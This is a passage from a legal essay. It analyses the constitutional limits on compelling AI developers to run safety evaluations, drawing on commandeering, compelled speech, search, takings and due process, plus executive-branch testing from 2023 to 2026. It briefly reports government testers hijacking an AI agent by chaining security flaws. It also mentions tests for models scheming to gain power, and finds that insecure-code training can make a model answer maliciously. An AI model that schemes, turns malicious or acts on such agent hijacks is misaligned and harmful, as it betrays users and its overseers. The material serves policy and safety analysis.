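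Apple won a similar dispute in Brooklyn that February. Magistrate Judge James Orenstein held that the All Writs Act did not let him make Apple extract data from another locked iPhone. Nobody had accused Apple of involvement in the phone owner's crime. According to ZwillGen's *NY Magistrate Rejects DOJ Request to Compel Apple to Extract iPhone Data* (2016), Orenstein said he was deciding whether the Act settled the matter, not whether the government should be able to force Apple to help.

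No higher court ruled on either dispute. In March the FBI got into the San Bernardino phone with an outside party's help, and the government withdrew its request. In April someone provided the passcode for the Brooklyn phone, and the government dropped its appeal. No court decided whether Congress could pass a law requiring Apple to write the software.

A statute requiring safety evaluations would avoid Apple's main objection, that Congress had not authorised the order. A developer would also struggle to call itself a bystander to a test of its own model's capabilities. But some evaluations could require special engineering. A developer asked to provide a model that does not refuse dangerous requests might object, as Apple did, to making a less safe version of its product for the government. The objection would be weaker if the developer already had such a version from an earlier stage of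 training, and stronger if it had to build one and hand it over.

### Congress may not order people into commerce

Congress can give companies these orders under its power to regulate interstate commerce. The most relevant limit on that power comes from *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), which also struck down the threat to states' Medicaid money. The Affordable Care Act required most people to have health insurance or pay a penalty. It also barred insurers from turning away people who were already ill, and Congress wanted healthy people to buy insurance so that their premiums would help cover the cost.

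Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the power to regulate commerce "presupposes the existence of commercial activity to be regulated". Someone without insurance was not active in that market, and Congress was trying to make him enter it. The government answered that almost everyone needs medical care eventually. Roberts replied that Congress could not regulate a person now just because he would probably buy something later, since the same reasoning would let it order people to buy vegetables for their health. Four dissenting Justices agreed with him about the commerce power. The insurance requirement survived because Roberts and the other four Justices upheld the penalty as a tax.

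Barnett had hoped for a broader ruling. Blackman (2010), in *Barnett on the Constitutionality of the Individual Mandate, and more on Commandeering*, quotes his prediction that Justice Scalia "could write in his sleep" an opinion calling such mandates an improper commandeering of the people. Scalia did vote against the insurance requirement, and Roberts cited *Printz* in explaining why the requirement was not a "proper" use of federal power. But neither Roberts nor the dissenters adopted a general rule against commandeering people. They distinguished between regulating what people already do and forcing them to do business.

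That distinction helps very few AI developers. A company that has hired researchers, bought chips and trained a model is already active in commerce. Development is itself economic activity, so a test required before release would regulate more than a future sale. Section 4 of the chemical law similarly covers companies that *intend* to manufacture a substance. In a passage quoted in *The Health Care Bill and the Courts* (Root, 2010), even Barnett accepted that the Court had long let Congress regulate and prohibit economic activities that substantially affect interstate commerce.

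The limit might matter if Congress tried to recruit evaluators, for example by ordering a cloud computing company that had never trained a model to open a testing business, or by ordering retired virologists to sell their services to AI laboratories. Those orders would look much more like the insurance requirement, and it would be legally safer for Congress to hire the virologists itself.

### Liberty, blame and cost for a company

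The Court gave three practical reasons for protecting states from federal orders: doing so preserves liberty, lets voters know whom to blame, and stops Congress from hiding the cost of its programmes. These reasons apply to companies to different degrees.

Protecting liberty is the weakest reason for extending the rule. States can check the federal government because they have their own elections, legislatures and police. An AI developer has none of these, and the people its models affect cannot vote it out. Companies sometimes protect people from the government, as Apple said it was doing in 2016, but testing whether a model helps with biological weapons does not make anyone less able to resist federal power. The greater danger is that officials might use tests to punish a developer they dislike, for example by demanding one expensive test after another. A law that covers all frontier developers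 and lets courts review each order, as the chemical law does, would reduce that danger without exempting anyone from testing.

Blame is harder to assess. If a federal test delays a popular model by two months, some customers will be angry with the developer, just as a gun buyer might have blamed the sheriff. But the developer can tell them that the law required the test. The Court worried about this confusion mainly because voters might punish the wrong elected officials, and a company's managers are not elected. Confusion could also help the developer. After an accident, the company could point to the federal test that its model had passed, and the agency could reply that the company ran the test. Congress can deal with this by stating who designs the test, who runs it and who interprets the result.

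Of the arguments against commandeering, the one about cost applies best to companies. Congress can take credit for safer AI without raising taxes, while developers pay and pass some of the expense on to their customers. Congress gives private companies less protection from such costs than it gives states. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, budget officials must estimate large new costs for both, but members of Congress get a special right to object to a bill only when the costs fall on states.

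Still, there is a good reason to treat the two differently. The sheriffs in *Printz* did not sell guns, and New York State had not produced the radioactive waste that Congress wanted it to own. O'Connor objected in the waste case partly because the state would be subsidising the companies that had. A developer that pays to test its own model bears the cost of a risk it created and expects to profit from. The Court and Congress have been more concerned with compensation when a company was helping to investigate someone else, as in the telephone case and the 1994 wiretap law.

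### Whether companies should have the states' protection

Anyone who would extend the anti-commandeering rule beyond the states has to explain why a government should not commandeer its own people. *The Individual Mandate, Sovereignty, and the Ends of Good Government* (2020), a reply to Barnett, poses this question. Barnett's answer was that the people are sovereign, as the states are. He argued that the federal government had made people do only a few things, all of them basic duties of citizenship, such as defending the country and paying for its operation.

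The argument is strongest when a company has to do the government's work. Suppose that, instead of setting up a testing agency, Congress orders the three largest developers to lend 50 engineers each, without pay, to test every other company's models and decide which ones may go on sale. Congress would get a national testing programme at almost no public expense. A start-up whose model failed would blame its rivals, and private managers would be using a power that ought to belong to public officials. The engineers would be in much the same position as the sheriffs, and it would seem odd if the Constitution protected a sheriff from a few hours of paperwork but placed no limit on this law.

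Developers ordered to test other companies' models could raise other constitutional objections. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors, partly because it gave private companies power over their rivals. The developers could also cite *NFIB* and argue that building models does not put them in the business of testing other people's. They could claim payment for their engineers' time under the Fifth Amendment, though the outcome would be uncertain. None of these arguments would help a developer required to test only its own model.

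Barnett's comparison with sovereignty is also weaker for a company than for a person, because a company is not one of the people who hold ultimate power under the Constitution. In *California Bankers*, Rehnquist relied on an earlier decision that denied corporations the same right to privacy as individuals. The Court has since expanded corporations' rights, particularly to speech, but it has never treated them as governments.

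The strongest objection to extending the rule to private parties comes from the history the Court used to justify it. The framers let Congress act directly on private parties because orders to states had failed. If Congress could command neither states nor companies, it would be weaker in this respect than the framers intended and would have to regulate the economy mostly by paying people to cooperate.

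The rule for states is also absolute. Applied unchanged to companies, it would threaten laws that require chemical tests, drug trials, bank reports and tax withholding by employers. A supporter of the extension could avoid that result by limiting the rule to orders that are unusually burdensome or have little to do with the company's own business. But judges would then be weighing burdens, reasons and safeguards, as they already do when a company invokes its own constitutional rights.

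## 1984 to 2026: speech, search and property rights as the real limits on compelled testing

A developer's best arguments against a federal safety evaluation rest on its own rights under the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments. The Fifth guarantees fair procedures as well as payment for property the government takes. States must respect the same rights, so rulings on California's disclosure laws are a good guide to how judges would treat a federal disclosure law.

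### Running a test and writing about it

Congress might require a developer to run a trial in which some novices plan the reconstruction of a virus with a model's help and others with only the internet. The company would recruit people, set them tasks and score their answers, which is no more obviously speech than testing a chemical's toxicity on quail. A developer could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court said that creating information, like publishing it, can be speech. But *Sorrell* concerned a state law that restricted the use of prescription records for marketing. Using it to forbid compulsory testing would also threaten mandatory drug trials and chemical tests, and few judges would want that result.

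The First Amendment matters more once the company has to put something in writing. After the trial, a law might require any of these statements:

- "Novices who used our model got 9 of the 14 steps right, and those without it got 5."
- "Products that our customers built on the model gave dangerous biological information to 40,000 people last year."
- "Our model creates a serious risk of a biological attack in the next five years."

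*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out for legislators the three tests that judges apply to such requirements. When a law dictates what someone must say, judges normally start with strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually fails. Commercial speech gets less protection. Under the intermediate scrutiny of *Central Hudson* (1980), the law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.

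The legal test that is easiest for the government to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients hurt by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He told them they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but left out that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. It reasoned that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about his own services, so a state may require him to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

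Courts have since applied *Zauderer* well beyond misleading advertisements, such as to country-of-origin labels on meat. Some judges want to limit it to deception again. Its requirement that the disclosed information be "uncontroversial" has been a larger threat to disclosure laws.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. Five Justices concluded that the clinics would probably win, noting that the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and that abortion was a controversial topic. The majority added that California could tell women about its services through its own public information campaign. It also said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or purely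 factual disclosures about commercial products.

A statement about a test result resembles those factual disclosures, but courts can now treat a warning as controversial when scientists dispute it. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that in 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a city's notice about radiation from mobile phones. It later rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Scientists also disagree about how much language models help people make biological weapons outside computer exercises, so a law that made developers print "this model can help terrorists" would invite the same objection.

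### What the Ninth Circuit has done with mandatory reports

Two Ninth Circuit decisions in 2024 strengthened the case against mandatory reports. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a California law on children's online privacy and safety. Before offering a new service that children were likely to use, a business had to report on whether its design could expose them to harmful content and make a plan to reduce the danger. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement, objecting that the law made companies act as "censors for the State".

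The court was concerned that California wanted companies to decide whether other people's lawful speech was harmful, which is a different problem from commandeering even though the complaint sounds similar. The judges said that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. A bioweapons evaluation fits that exception fairly well, because it measures what a product can do and doesn't require a judgment about which opinions children should see.

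*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required social media companies to tell the state twice a year how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The trial judge had upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit again applied strict scrutiny, because the companies had to take positions on politically charged subjects. The court suggested that California could still require them to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies.

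California argued that the First Amendment did not cover the children's safety reports because the state had promised to keep them confidential. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, since businesses still had to write the reports. Under that reasoning, a developer could object even to a report that only one federal office would read. The D.C. Circuit had been more accepting of compelled reporting in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), where an investment manager objected to disclosing its holdings to the SEC. The court gave weight to the fact that the manager was reporting to the agency and not to the public. That decision could help a federal testing law, because companies often challenge federal agencies in the D.C. Circuit.

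The D.C. Circuit also distinguished between requiring an investigation and requiring a label in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015). A federal rule required companies to find out whether their products contained minerals whose sale financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some then had to describe their products as not "found to be DRC conflict free". The court struck down the required description but left the duty to investigate in place. Congress could similarly require AI developers to run safety tests without prescribing how they describe their products.

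The most useful comparison for AI developers is now a November 9, 2026, ruling on two California climate laws. One requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The other would make companies with more than $500 million publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes how the court treated each duty.

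| What the company must report | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys | Intermediate scrutiny | California may enforce the duty |
| Emissions from its suppliers, customers and others | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| Its financial risks from climate change | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |

The court accepted that accurate figures on a company's own emissions help investors. It was not convinced about figures on others' emissions, because companies would have to ask their suppliers for data or estimate it from industry averages, and neither method would be accurate enough to justify the burden. The risk reports required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to reputation, and to make value judgments about how climate change should affect their business.

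The three statements about the bioweapons trial closely match these duties. A developer's score on its own model is like a factory's measurement of its own emissions, and Congress could probably make the company publish it. The figure of 40,000 depends on products that other companies run, so the developer might have to guess. The statement about an attack in the next five years is a prediction on a disputed subject. Congress might defend requiring it by arguing that preventing biological attacks is more urgent than informing investors, but the agency could read the test results and publish its own prediction.

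Even the score involves some judgment, because someone chose the 14 steps, what counted as right and how hard to push the model. A developer forced to use a method it considers misleading would have a better First Amendment argument than one that reports the results of its own method. Letting each company add an explanation beside the official score would reduce the problem.

The court also thought California could have reduced emissions by regulating them directly, which it considered a smaller burden on speech. By the same reasoning, if an AI model is an ordinary product, Congress may be freer to stop a company from selling a dangerous model than to make the company call it dangerous.

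The ruling settles only what California may enforce while the lawsuit continues, and either side can ask the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). The trial judge must also decide whether the rule on suppliers' emissions can be separated from the rest of the law that contains it. If it can't, California may also lose the part of that law that the appeals court allowed.

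### xAI and the training-data law

The first important case about AI disclosures concerns AB 2013, a California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data on twelve topics, including the data's sources, its size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. Elon Musk's xAI sued in the last days of 2025. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports xAI's argument that the law also discriminates by viewpoint, because it lets developers of security and military models keep their data secret but not, for example, developers of creative-writing models.

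In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because, according to a passage quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy, they give people information for choosing among models. He rejected xAI's claim that California's real aim was to root out bias in training data. The company had relied on testimony from one of the bill's supporters, and the statute did not mention bias.

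Bernal's choice of test was less favourable to the state. He suggested that the summaries might be factual and uncontroversial, but hesitated to apply *Zauderer* to disclosures that did not correct misleading advertising. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead, and thought it too early to tell whether California was asking for more than it needed. Sokhansanj and Arnold note his warning that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning.

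The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026, nine days after its climate ruling. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had published no decision by November 28 and that the law remained in force. California says the summaries help people judge where a model's biases and limits might come from. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports disclosure. It argued in a brief, described in *xAI v. Bonta* (Knight Institute, 2026), that AI companies control too much of what the public can learn about their systems.

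A rule requiring published safety scores could fare better or worse in court than AB 2013. The scores would clearly help a hospital choose between two models, so their link to a sale is strong. But Sokhansanj and Arnold observe that judges tend to be more suspicious of disclosures that make a product look harmful than of those that only explain how it works. A poor bioweapons score could drive customers away, whereas a list of data sources does little damage to a company's reputation.

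California's SB 53 raises a similar difficulty. It requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and information about how they assess and reduce risks. The *X Corp.* judges said California could require roughly the kind of disclosure a developer makes when it publishes a policy it already follows, but a developer that has to give its view of a catastrophic risk is much closer to the companies that won the climate case.

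### Whether a model is itself speech

Developers' more ambitious argument is that the model is speech, so any restriction on releasing it is censorship. The argument starts from the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s without an export licence. A federal judge and then a Ninth Circuit panel treated his source code as protected expression. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the panel's opinion, and the Supreme Court never took up the question.

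Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Programmers write training code, teach it in courses and read one another's versions, but nobody discusses trillions of parameters individually. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, makes the same distinction and describes weights as mainly instructions for a machine. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 Lawfare essay whose writers disagreed about whether a California safety bill was good policy, adds that no human writes the weights and hardly anyone can read them.

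The outputs are harder to classify because they are mostly sentences. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said that the makers of a chatbot had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticizes that remark as contrary to law and logic. The Cato Institute also argues that AI tools are speech, because they represent their developers' views and choices and give users many new ways to express themselves.

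On the other side, *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that a model intends nothing, so its output contains no speech to protect and users have no speech right to receive it. Lawfare gives the example of a chatbot that describes the mating habits of the western corn rootworm to a user when nobody at the company knows or cares about the subject, which makes it difficult to say whose message it is. Salib also denies that outputs are protected speech, but thinks the First Amendment still gives them some protection, as it does when the government regulates listening or loudspeakers.

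A developer's lawyer might reply that the First Amendment can apply even without a human speaker, because the Supreme Court also protects listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it protected Americans who wanted to receive communist propaganda from abroad, whatever rights the foreign authors had. Mark and Scher accept part of this argument. They expect courts to protect text that people create with a model, much as courts protect other speech made with tools, without giving the model any rights.

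The dispute matters less for a law that requires only testing, because the developer can still release the model, its customers can still use it, and nobody has to say anything to the public. The Lawfare essay goes further and argues that a state could require experts to try to make a model design a bioweapon, and that the state could hold back a model that did so. It compares this to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

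### Approval before release

An approval rule makes the speech question unavoidable. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before it happens. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as requiring the government to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

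The government briefly met that standard in 1979, when a trial judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper then published similar information, and the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could consider it. The episode gives some support for a ban on publishing detailed weapons instructions, but only weak support for holding back a general-purpose model that might produce such instructions among millions of harmless answers.

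Mark and Scher think approval of AI models would more closely resemble a licensing system, which judges treat less harshly than an outright ban. The Supreme Court set the main conditions for such systems in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas showed them. Under *Freedman* and later cases, officials must follow clear standards and decide promptly, applicants must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal.

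Drug approval would fail those conditions if drugs were speech, because the company must prove its case and wait for the agency's decision before selling. A cautious Congress could reverse that default for AI by giving the agency 30 days to examine a model and letting the developer release it on day 31 if the agency had not objected. To keep the model off the market for longer, the agency would have to persuade a judge. This would give up some safety but make the law easier to defend.

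Congress might not need all these safeguards if the rule were content-neutral, meaning it applied regardless of the ideas expressed. Mark and Scher argue that safety tests check for dangerous conduct, such as scheming to gain power or helping with weapons, rather than disfavoured opinions. They contrast this with the behaviour of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests.

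They also give two good reasons to doubt that a court would agree. In most tests the evaluator examines text, and so has to decide which words are too dangerous. Training a model to pass can also change what it says about other subjects. Researchers have found, for example, that training a model to write insecure code sometimes makes it give malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code. A requirement aimed only at weapons might therefore alter a model's political answers by accident.

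If a judge applied strict scrutiny, the government's best precedent would be *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let Congress forbid a human rights group from training designated terrorist organisations in peaceful dispute resolution, without making the government prove that an attack was imminent. The government could use that reasoning to defend a rule on models that help with biological weapons. Mark and Scher expect fears of losing control of an AI system to persuade fewer judges, because those fears are more abstract.

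Regulation matters more to both sides when a developer releases a model's weights, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate such models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. That seems sensible, because deadlines and court review would burden the government little if weights turn out not to be speech, and might keep courts from striking down the law if they are.

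### When inspectors ask for weights or records

The Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace inspectors normally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one without suspecting the business of breaking the law if they chose it under a neutral inspection plan.

Inspectors need no warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police asked Joseph Burger, who owned a Brooklyn junkyard, for his licence and his list of vehicles. He had neither, and they searched the yard and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search. It held that warrantless inspections require a substantial government interest in regulating the business, a need to inspect without a warrant, and a statute that substitutes for a warrant by telling owners what to expect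 and limiting when, where and what officials can inspect.

Los Angeles tried to extend this approach to hotels. A city ordinance required them to keep details of their guests for 90 days and show the records to any police officer who asked. Operators who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because it gave operators no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they had to obey it. The hotels did not challenge the duty to keep the records.

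Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in *Patel* that the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards. She refused to add hotels because they pose no clear and significant risk to the public. Frontier AI arguably does pose such a risk, though it lacks a long history of detailed regulation. The government could answer with *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), where the Court upheld warrantless mine inspections and observed that a long history of regulation cannot be essential, because otherwise a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify.

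Congress would be unwise to rest a testing law on that argument when it could provide the review that *Patel* requires. An agency could send the developer a written order for specified records, and the developer could have ten days to ask a judge to cancel or narrow it before any fine began to run. The judge would check that the agency had authority to ask, that the records were relevant, and that the order was specific and not unreasonably burdensome. A demand for the logs of one model's bioweapons evaluation should pass easily, but "all documents about safety" might be too broad.

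An order to hand over a model's weights would be much harder to justify. The developer could argue that taking a copy is unnecessary because evaluators can work through an interface. The agency would have to explain what it could learn only from a copy and how it would protect that copy from theft.

Review need not give a dishonest company time to destroy evidence. The *Patel* majority said that an officer who feared tampering could guard the hotel's register until the hearing. An agency regulating AI could likewise order a developer to preserve its logs and saved versions of the model while a judge considered the dispute. In an emergency, officials could act without waiting for the judge.

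Having an IVO do the inspection would probably not avoid these rules. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways gave their workers under federal regulations, because the government had done so much to bring the tests about. However, a company cannot withhold its records by claiming the right against self-incrimination, which belongs only to individuals.

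### Trade secrets and the price of disclosure

If the developer loses these arguments, it may have to give an agency its training methods, its internal test results and an account of how users defeat its safeguards. Some of this information would be worth a lot to a competitor. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the main case on what the government may do with such information.

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides with EPA. Congress changed the law to let EPA use one company's data when considering another's application and release much of the safety data to the public. Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation. The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property and that revealing one can destroy its value. But whether the change took Monsanto's property depended on how the law protected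 the data when Monsanto submitted it.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What federal law then promised | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No clear guarantee of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | EPA would protect information marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| After September 1978 | EPA could use and disclose data on stated terms | No |

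Justice O'Connor dissented in part, because she thought Monsanto had good reason to expect secrecy before 1972 as well. Even for the middle period, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not stop EPA from using the data for a public purpose.

An AI statute should therefore say from the start which information the agency will publish. A developer that submits a report in 2028 under a law promising publication has little ground to object when the report is published. A promise of confidentiality makes companies more willing to be frank, but if Congress makes that promise and reverses it in 2030, the government may have to pay for whatever it reveals from the earlier reports.

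This advice is weakest in assuming that a company accepts the terms by choosing to sell its product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court rejected a similar argument about farmers who had to surrender part of their raisin crop. It held that selling raisins is not a special government benefit and distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances. A federal appeals court had also sided with the sellers in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), blocking a Massachusetts law that could have made public the ingredients of each cigarette brand. Developers would argue that selling a model, like selling raisins, is not a special government benefit. The government would compare models to pesticides, and a poor score on a bioweapons evaluation would strengthen that comparison.

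xAI has made this argument about training data too. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Judge Bernal accepted that training data might be a trade secret, but Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that xAI had not shown how its datasets or methods differed from its competitors'. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which made it harder for xAI to say that compliance would ruin it.

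To win such a claim, a company therefore has to identify the secret and explain its value. The mere fact that a model passed a test is unlikely to qualify. The exact prompts that defeat the model's safeguards might, and the public would also have reasons to want them kept secret.

Requiring a company to let evaluators work inside its offices raises another property issue. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Court held that this was a taking because it gave outsiders a right to enter private land, but said that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not be takings. A law that let evaluators in for a defined inspection should therefore not be a taking, though one that gave a rival's engineers permanent access to the building would risk being one.

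### Notice and a hearing

Due process requires the government to treat a company fairly when it takes away something the law protects. Judges usually decide how much procedure is enough using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They consider what the company stands to lose, how likely officials are to make a mistake and how much another safeguard would help, and how much that safeguard would burden the government.

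The company must first have a legal interest at stake. A firm already selling a model has a stronger claim than one that has only applied for permission, since an applicant may have no right to a licence. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), which draws on the same research as the paper with Scher, recommends that the government define when developers acquire a legal interest in their models. A statute could say, for example, that a developer is entitled to release any model that meets the published criteria. The agency would then have to give evidence and reasons for failing a model.

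Classified evidence complicates a hearing, but it doesn't excuse the government from giving one. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before losing its property. A developer whose model worried the intelligence agencies could expect at least the same protections.

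In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In *Hodel*, the mining case in which it first warned against commandeering state legislatures, the Supreme Court also upheld federal inspectors' power to close a dangerous mine immediately, because the owner could get a prompt hearing later. An agency could probably order a developer to suspend a model that was helping someone build a weapon that week, but it would struggle to justify suspending a model without a prior hearing because it had scored two points above a threshold in a routine test.

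Fair notice also means that a company must be able to tell what the law requires. A duty to test for biological risk, with no further detail, would be too vague, and xAI has made a similar complaint about AB 2013. Congress could set the general duty and let an agency publish the details, as it does for chemicals, as long as the agency publishes them before imposing fines.

Developers are unlikely to defeat a testing requirement just by arguing that it is unreasonable. Mark and Scher do not expect AI rules to violate substantive due process, which limits what government may do even when its procedures are fair. Courts uphold most economic regulation if the legislature had some rational basis for it.

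### From safest to most exposed

The ranking below assumes a federal statute that applies to every frontier developer and requires testing for biological weapons risks. The order of the last two mandates, compelled opinions on risk and approval before release, is debatable. Courts have already blocked several laws that required opinions on risk, while approval is legally vulnerable mainly because a court might decide that models are speech. A judge who saw a model as an ordinary product would find approval easier to uphold than a compelled opinion. Approval ranks last here because a developer could challenge it on speech, property and fair procedure grounds together, and because a loss in court would leave the government without its main means of keeping a dangerous model off the market.

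| Mandate | Developer's best objection | How Congress could reduce the risk | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | The duty is too vague | Define the test and the models it covers | Very low |
| Confidential government testing | Unreasonable search, or loss of trade secrets | Allow review before compliance, and leave the weights on the developer's servers | Low |
| Published results | Compelled speech, or loss of trade secrets | Ask for facts about the developer's own model, and say in advance what will become public | Moderate |
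| Compelled opinions on risk | Compelled speech, under strict scrutiny | Have the agency publish its own opinion | High |
| Approval before release | Prior restraint, and denial of a fair hearing | Set narrow criteria and a short deadline, and make the government justify a refusal in court | Highest if models are speech, much lower if they are not |

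## 2023 to 2026: testing by executive order, agreement and pressure

Congress could probably require safety evaluations, but by late 2026 it had not done so. Presidents Biden and Trump relied on older statutes, voluntary agreements and threats instead. A developer could therefore object that the president lacks legal authority for his actions, an objection it would not have against an act of Congress.

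The Supreme Court upheld that objection in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled six to three for the steel companies because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave Truman the power to do this. The majority did not doubt that Congress could have authorised the seizure.

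### Reporting under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 mainly helps the government get what it needs for national defence. It lets the president put the government's orders ahead of other customers' orders, and section 705 lets him demand information from companies when he needs it to administer the Act. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime.

President Biden relied on the Act in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. The order covered developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. They had to tell the government about their training plans, their protections for the model's weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. Until the government published testing guidance, developers had to report whatever results they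 had on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons. The order did not clearly require anyone to run a test, so a developer that had never studied a danger might have had little to report.

The Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. It would have required a company to report every quarter whether it had trained a model above the threshold or planned to do so within six months, and then to answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

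Critics objected that Congress had written the Act to secure supplies for national defence. Section 705 allows the government to gather information for that purpose, and they thought a standing duty to report on the safety of commercial software was regulation rather than information-gathering. The government answered that the military would depend on these models and needed to know whether they were reliable. The Commerce Department had also used section 705 for decades to make companies answer surveys about defence industries.

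The government had the better argument as long as it only asked questions. Its argument would have been much weaker if it had used section 705 to order new tests or delay a release, because a power to collect information does not naturally include the power to do either. No court decided the question. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the Commerce Department never finished the rule.

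### Agreements with the federal testing centre

Voluntary testing continued after the change of president. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks. Later that year, it and its British counterpart tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

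The agreements do not make CAISI a regulator. NIST writes standards and does research, and it cannot fine a developer that stops cooperating or keep a model off the market. A developer that has consented to the tests can hardly object that they are an unreasonable search or that no statute authorised them.

The tests can still be useful. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. By combining them with another attack, the testers could take control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Companies have their own reasons to want that kind of help, so voluntary testing is most dependable when the developer and the government are worried about the same thing, and less so when a bad result would delay a profitable launch.

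### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration became more interested in testing after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, which helps both defenders and attackers. An early draft of a new executive order would have given the government 90 days to review such models, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Trump rejected that draft because he feared it would stifle innovation.

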